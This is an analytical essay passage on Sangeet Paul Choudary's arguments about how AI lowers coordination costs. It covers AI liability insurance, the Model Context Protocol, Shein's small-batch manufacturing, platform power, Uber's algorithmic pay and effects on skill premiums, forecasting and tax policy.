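Choudary proposes insurance as the answer to liability. Clients pay a consulting firm both for a solution and for bearing some of the risk that it is wrong. He argues that as AI tools standardise the solution, the risk becomes easier to price, and new kinds of insurers working with the toolmakers could take it over. He cites farming as a precedent, where companies such as Climate Corporation collected data on soil and weather that only local experts used to know, which allowed insurers to price the risk.

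Farming is easier to insure. A field's soil changes slowly and the weather has a long record. Developers replace AI models every few months, so last year's losses from AI are a poor guide to next year's. Those losses may also arrive together. If a thousand building sites use the same model and it misreads the same symbol, the insurer faces a thousand claims at once.

Insurers would also need comparable records of what went wrong. According to an interview in Farsight, the market can price AI risks in general once there are standardised incident reports, auditable logs and clear disclosure formats. If so, the firms on a building site could avoid agreeing on a format for their drawings, but they would still need a common format for accident reports.

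### The new standards for AI agents

AI developers are still writing new standards, which suggests that AI has not made them unnecessary. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside data and software. Linking four models to 50 services could otherwise take 200 separate connections. With MCP, each model and each service needs to support the protocol only once, which makes 54 implementations. This is the same saving as with the ten building firms, and it comes from a common standard.

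The Monexus' *The Quiet Protocol War* (2026) reported in June that MCP was rapidly becoming the default way to connect agents, with Google, Microsoft and GitHub all shipping implementations. Walmart, which once pushed its suppliers to adopt barcodes, has used it for agents that serve customers, staff, engineers and suppliers, according to Techmeme's *Walmart consolidates its AI agents into four "super agents"*. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, as *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) recounts, and its rival OpenAI contributed a protocol of its own.

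The number of connections is a poor measure of how much they are used. In *MCP in Practice*, Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues examined 2,874 MCP servers, the programs that make a service available to agents. The ten most popular had 45.7% of the stars that developers had given these projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars measure interest more than use, but this concentration suggests that many agents rely on a few services.

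None of this refutes Choudary's claim in its narrow form. MCP's co-creator, in a16z's *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation*, calls the protocol "a very boring specification" that defines how an AI application and an integration talk to each other. It governs how a model requests a file from a drawing archive, but it does not standardise the drawing or define whether "done" means installed or inspected. The software developers agree on the connection so that the architect and the electrician don't have to agree on anything. The shipping container worked in much the same way, standardising the box but not its contents.

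AI coordination still needs prior agreement at some level. Agents can manage without a protocol to some extent. Towson notes that AI can flip between browser tabs and paste information from one system into another, as people do. But developers still adopted MCP, presumably because a direct connection is cheaper and more reliable. Rosenblat and colleagues found that computer and web automation was one of the largest categories, so agents also use MCP to reach websites and programs that don't support it.

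MCP's rapid adoption also weakens Choudary's premise that agreement is too slow and difficult to wait for. The first international agreement on container sizes came eight years after McLean's first voyage, while MCP went from release to shared governance in about one year. But MCP was an easy case because it was new and few companies' profits depended on the old way of connecting agents. Autodesk has much more to lose from a common format for building designs.

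MCP also doesn't guarantee access. AI Frontiers' *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* points out that the protocol can reach only what a service chooses to expose, and therefore calls for guaranteed access to users' own data at the major platforms.

Choudary accepts that standards will remain. In the later OSVerse interview, he says that getting different formats to work together takes "completely open protocols". He also expects translation to produce new standards. He predicts that once enough construction firms make their decisions through a start-up's AI system, the start-up will want to impose its own interfaces on the companies whose formats it used to translate.

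## Who gains and who loses when coordination gets cheaper

A start-up that begins by translating other companies' files and later dictates the formats they use would gain from cheaper coordination. To find the other winners, and the losers, Choudary asks what holds a job, a firm or an industry together. In the OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, he describes each of these as a bundle of work that lasts as long as some constraint makes its parts hard to separate. When a technology removes the constraint, the parts separate (unbundling) and someone combines them in a new way (rebundling).

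Choudary uses education as an example in Getting Smart's *Sangeet Paul Choudary on Reshuffle*. Courses are splitting into modules, degrees into smaller credentials, and nine-to-five jobs into many forms of work. An employer might hire someone for a single project because they completed a six-week module, and the university would lose the fees for the rest of the degree. The theory explains why a bundle can split up, but it doesn't predict what will replace it or who will own the replacement, so Choudary relies on cases for those questions.

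### Shein's small batches

His most detailed example is the online clothing company Shein. Fashion companies used to send experts to Milan and Tokyo to look for trends, then produce a whole collection without knowing what would sell. Choudary told CXOTalk that Shein collects data from social media and the rest of the internet, uses it to create many small variations of style, and orders 50 to 100 units of each from its manufacturing partners, then reorders the designs that sell and drops the others. Shein's *Our On-Demand Business Model* puts the first batch at 100 to 200 units. Shein sends the designs to a network of small Chinese manufacturers through an "Uber-like bidding system", according to a case study by the business school CKGSB, and the clothes reach customers around the world within 25 days.

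Suppose a retailer has 100 designs, of which ten would sell 5,000 each and the rest only 100 each. If it can't predict which will sell well and orders 600 of each, it makes 60,000 garments and sells 15,000. If it orders 100 of each, sees which ten sell out first and then orders another 4,900 of each of those, it makes 59,000 and sells them all. In practice some early successes fade, but the arithmetic shows why small batches are so valuable.

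Small batches are largely a substitute for prediction, since a retailer with perfect foresight would have picked the ten winners at the start and skipped the test. They work only if factories will accept an order for 100 dresses and then make thousands more at short notice, which requires coordination. Prediction still helps Shein choose which designs to test and interpret the first days of sales. It also helps with coordination, since Choudary says the company learns which designs suit which factories. The bidding mostly saves transaction costs, because it finds a manufacturer and settles a price.

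Coordination looks like the more distinctive part of this system, but these accounts don't measure the parts separately, and some of Shein's success had other causes. Towson (2021), in *Shein Is Low-Priced DTC Apparel at the Speed of Algorithms*, considered Shein mostly a direct-to-consumer seller of low-priced clothing. Shein also benefited from an American rule that let parcels worth up to $800 enter the country duty-free. After that exemption ended, it began shipping its bestsellers in bulk to American warehouses, according to Sacra's *Sherwin Xia, co-founder of Trendsi, on building the Shein for Utah moms*.

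Shein is also a poor example of coordination without consensus, because its manufacturers work inside a system that Shein runs. Cross-Border Magazine's *Shein Opens Its Supply Chain to Other Fashion Brands* describes a programme that lets other labels use this system, with batches as small as about 100 units per style. A young designer can now test a dress with little money up front, but then relies on Shein for manufacturing, storage, delivery and a place to sell.

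### Does the translating layer become a platform?

Choudary hopes that AI will let small firms take part in an industry without adopting a dominant firm's standard. He also told CXOTalk that the economy is becoming "winner-take-most". A system with more data performs better, which attracts more users, who supply more data. He expects each winner to last only until a new technology reshuffles the market.

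TikTok is an example of how a new platform can overcome an incumbent's advantage. Facebook and Instagram filled a user's feed with posts from people the user followed, so a new platform without those connections had little to show. TikTok showed videos of under a minute and learned from what people watched. Someone might watch ten in a session, compared with one or two on YouTube, which gave TikTok enough data to fill a feed for a user who followed nobody.

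New rounds don't always unseat the old winners, however. When manufacturers began putting internet connections into household devices, start-ups sold devices below cost and hoped to earn money from the data later. Established companies gave the data services away to make their own devices more attractive, and they won. Repeated rounds limit how long one company stays on top, but even when the winner changes, a small supplier may have a new dominant firm to deal with.

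Who gains also depends on whether a translating layer gains the kind of power that platforms gained. Choudary told the OSVerse that power could settle at a single point or across a combination of layers. Translation alone seems a weak basis for that power. If an electrician's AI can read every file on a building project, the electrician gains little when the plumber uses the same product, so the product mostly lacks a platform's network effects. A rival product that reads the same files could replace it.

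An AI coordination layer becomes harder to leave once it keeps a project's shared record. After a year, it holds the corrections people have made, such as which corridor the electrician means by "outside 314", and ten firms treat its schedule as the current one. A firm that switches to a rival product may no longer see the same record as the other nine. A start-up that keeps this record could gain power much like a platform's, unless its customers can take the record with them when they leave.

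It would still depend on the companies that make the underlying AI models. *The Real Shifts Happening with AI* (Shrinath V, 2025) lists the conflict between tool providers and the firms that use their tools as one of the four main tensions in *Reshuffle*. Choudary's account of design software follows the same pattern. Figma took customers from Adobe by letting whole teams work on shared design elements online. He now thinks Anthropic's models threaten Figma because they can infer how those elements fit together.

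### Hayek's shopkeeper

Economists disagree about whether AI will concentrate decisions or spread them out. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because too much of the necessary knowledge is local. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery, for example, and such knowledge is often hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI removes much of this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can store and use.

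Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. The question is who should own the ovens. A manager who owns them has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she would keep some of the benefit if she fell out with headquarters. A headquarters that owns both sets can make the cafés' decisions fit together. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, before the increase, that she could achieve on her own. Central ownership is certain to be better when

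λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the value of the manager's effort by more than 60%. This assumes that headquarters can obtain what she knows. If she can't pass that knowledge on, the model implies the opposite, that she should own the ovens.

AI also lets headquarters deal with more cafés at once. In the version of the model with N managers, of whom headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

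λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 20 of them needs λ above about 6, while one that can handle all 100 needs λ above only about 1.2. The economists therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from earlier information technology. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. This decline fits their prediction but may have other causes, and they caution that past trends may not carry over to more powerful AI. They also expect local decision-making to keep some advantages when conditions change quickly or unusual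 cases matter.

The model assumes that the two managers can't make a deal with each other unless headquarters takes part, which rules out the arrangement Choudary has in mind, where independent firms coordinate directly. The economists justify a central hub partly by the number of connections it saves, but AI translation would make direct connections easy as well. They acknowledge that AI could send headquarters' knowledge out to the managers, which would favour decentralisation.

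*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) makes the opposite forecast, that AI agents will favour markets over firms by making it cheaper to buy from outside. Each forecast concerns one of the two costs Coase compared, the cost of buying from outside and the cost of organising work inside a firm, so either could be right, depending on which cost falls faster in a given industry.

Both could even come true in the same industry. Shein buys from many independent manufacturers but decides what they make, how much, and when to make more. Someone who only counted separately owned firms would see a lively market and miss how far Shein has centralised these decisions.

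### Drivers and data scientists

Choudary similarly divides workers into those "above the algorithm", who build and improve the algorithms that allocate work, and those "below" it, who get their work from those algorithms. Uber's data scientists are above, with high pay and shares in the company, and its drivers are below. Digital Leadership Associates' *Do you work above or below the algorithm?* gives a broader definition from the book, in which anyone who uses algorithms to achieve outsized results is above. By that definition, a freelance designer who directs ten AI agents but gets all her jobs from a marketplace's algorithm is both above and below.

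Choudary makes his argument about pay most fully in an earlier newsletter essay, *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary*. Good taxi drivers once stood out for their knowledge of the streets, as in London. Google Maps gave any driver with a phone much of that knowledge, and Uber then put these drivers into one pool. They had to accept rides without knowing the destination and keep up their acceptance rates. Choudary describes the result as a commodities market, in which interchangeable workers compete until pay falls to the lowest level that clears the market.

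Uber moved to algorithmic pay-setting in 2022, and Kala (2025) used the staggered timing of the change to estimate its effects. Drivers' average earnings per trip fell significantly. Pay also became more personalised and more unequal, and drivers who rarely rejected trips lost more. Kala considers this consistent with an algorithm that learns the lowest pay each driver will accept.

This supports Choudary's claim that the algorithm itself lowered pay, but it fits badly with his commodities market, where every driver would earn the same amount for the same trip. The drivers apparently lost money because Uber could tell them apart. Requiring Uber to disclose how it sets pay might help with that problem, but it would do little for workers who really were interchangeable.

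Drivers also waited less between trips. A driver who goes from two trips an hour at $12 each to 2.3 trips at $11 earns $25.30 an hour instead of $24. A fall in earnings per trip doesn't establish that hourly earnings fell, though it does show that the platform controls the terms. Rollert (2026), in *Uber and the Dark Arts of Algorithmic Management*, expects other employers to automate management in similar ways. One of Choudary's readers, who works in online advertising, told him this had already happened in that industry, where skilled staff spent years training the algorithms that then took over the decisions that had made the staff valuable.

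### The typist and the skill premium

Choudary uses the typist to explain how a job can disappear even though people still do its main task. On a typewriter, a mistake or a late change could mean retyping the page, so it made sense to employ someone who typed quickly and accurately. Word processors made corrections almost effortless, so managers who typed badly could write their own letters and fix the mistakes, and the typist's job went away. The word processor didn't automate typing itself, but it did automate retyping, which was a large part of the work, so the example shows automation and reorganisation acting together.

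Choudary's contrasting case is the anaesthesiologist. He says machines perform all of this doctor's tasks in the operating room. That is an exaggeration, but his point is that hospitals pay for someone to manage the risk to the patient. The comparison suggests that workers should worry less about which tasks AI can do and more about whether the reason for employing them still holds.

According to Choudary's essay, augmentation can leave a worker's premium unchanged, raise it by making the worker more productive or freeing time for better work, lower it by letting more people do the job, or end in full automation. He considers the third outcome very likely. The premium here is the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages, which can fall without anyone's pay falling, so the essay's title is stronger than its argument. If an expert earns $60 an hour and a novice $30, the premium is 2. If AI raises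 the novice's pay to $45 and the expert still earns $60, the premium falls to 1.33. The expert loses money only if the larger supply of capable workers drives the rate down, and growing demand for the work could prevent that.

There is fairly good evidence that AI narrows differences in skill in some jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped less experienced customer-support agents most and the best agents little. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, research and commercial staff also produced more similar proposals when they used AI. Choudary overstates such findings when he tells CXOTalk that less-skilled workers with AI do "much better" than higher-skilled workers with AI, though his argument only requires AI to narrow the gap between them.

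There is much less evidence that this has lowered pay. Harvey (2026), in *AI May Not Take Your Job — But It Might Take Your Salary*, reports on an Anthropic study that found no spike in unemployment since late 2022 among workers whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. In computer science, AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks, but people were using it for only 33%. Steady employment neither contradicts nor supports Choudary, who predicts lower pay more than lost jobs. A reader commenting on Choudary's essay objects that rising productivity increases what people can buy, through lower prices or higher wages. That may be true for workers as a group, but a translator whose rates have halved can still be worse off.

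Choudary is most worried about beginners, even though the smaller gap should be good news for them. He told the OSVerse that firms may prefer a well-trained AI to an untrained person, which would leave young people without the early jobs in which they learn judgement. Both claims can be true if AI makes beginners more productive but also makes hiring them less necessary. If so, the experiments could miss the largest losses, because they study people who already have jobs.

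### Can AI spot an opportunity?

In the late-2025 CXOTalk interview, Choudary predicted a split between "sensors", who notice new opportunities and earn a lot, and "executors", who use AI to act on them and earn less. His reason was that AI "cannot sense new opportunities" or spot weak signals of change.

That was already hard to reconcile with Choudary's description of Shein's system, which he says picks up new tastes from scattered online data before they become obvious. His earlier essay had also predicted that AI agents would scan their environment and make plans, and that only a few people would outdo them through original thought. By 2026 he was using AI to search his own notes for gaps in his thinking and connections he had missed.

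Forecasting is a harder test. Good forecasters have to notice small pieces of evidence and decide how much each should change their estimate. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before. The unqualified claim that AI can't spot weak signals is therefore no longer tenable, at least when someone has already written the question.

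A forecaster might be asked to estimate the chance that a city will allow taller timber buildings by June. An entrepreneur usually isn't given a question, and has to realise that timber rules matter, imagine a business that would profit from a change and decide that it is worth trying. Forecasting contests don't test the first two steps. Researchers could test them by asking AI systems and experienced investors to propose new businesses, funding a random selection from each and comparing the results after a few years.

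Choudary has a better reason to expect some people to keep their premium. In the interview with Getting Smart, he defines judgement as choosing a course of action and taking on the risk that comes with it. An AI may find the opportunity in timber buildings, but somebody has to put up the money and lose it if the rules don't change. This argument doesn't depend on limits to what AI can do. If he is right, though, the advantage goes to people who already have money or a reputation to risk, which is bleaker than a world that rewards curiosity.

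### Tax and regulation

Choudary expects AI to shift a lot of income from labour to capital. He told CXOTalk that existing systems of taxation and redistribution won't work under those conditions and that governments need "completely new mechanisms". He also wants regulation that adapts as technology changes and draws on many points of observation instead of a single authority at the top.

These proposals are very general. In the interview he doesn't name a tax, a rate or an agency. He is slightly more specific in his essay, where he suggests taxing particular AI activities to offset lost wages, though he concedes that a shrinking skill premium is far harder to address. Even that tax would require defining which work counts as an AI activity. If an accountant rewrites half of an AI's draft audit, the tax office has to decide whether the AI or the accountant did the audit.

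Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list more concrete options from other researchers without endorsing them. Governments could create social wealth funds, which hold investments for the public, or pay a universal dividend. They could also strengthen people's rights to move their data, or require companies to make their systems work together. The last two would directly affect the translating layer, because construction firms that could take their shared project record to a rival provider would be harder to lock in.

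Regulators could also learn from trials. A city might require Uber to report drivers' hourly earnings, try a minimum rate in some districts for six months, and then keep, change or drop it depending on the results. The regulator would have to consider passengers as well as drivers and shareholders, because Kala found that passenger fares fell too. Some of what drivers lost per trip may have gone to passengers, and a tax on capital would not recover that money.
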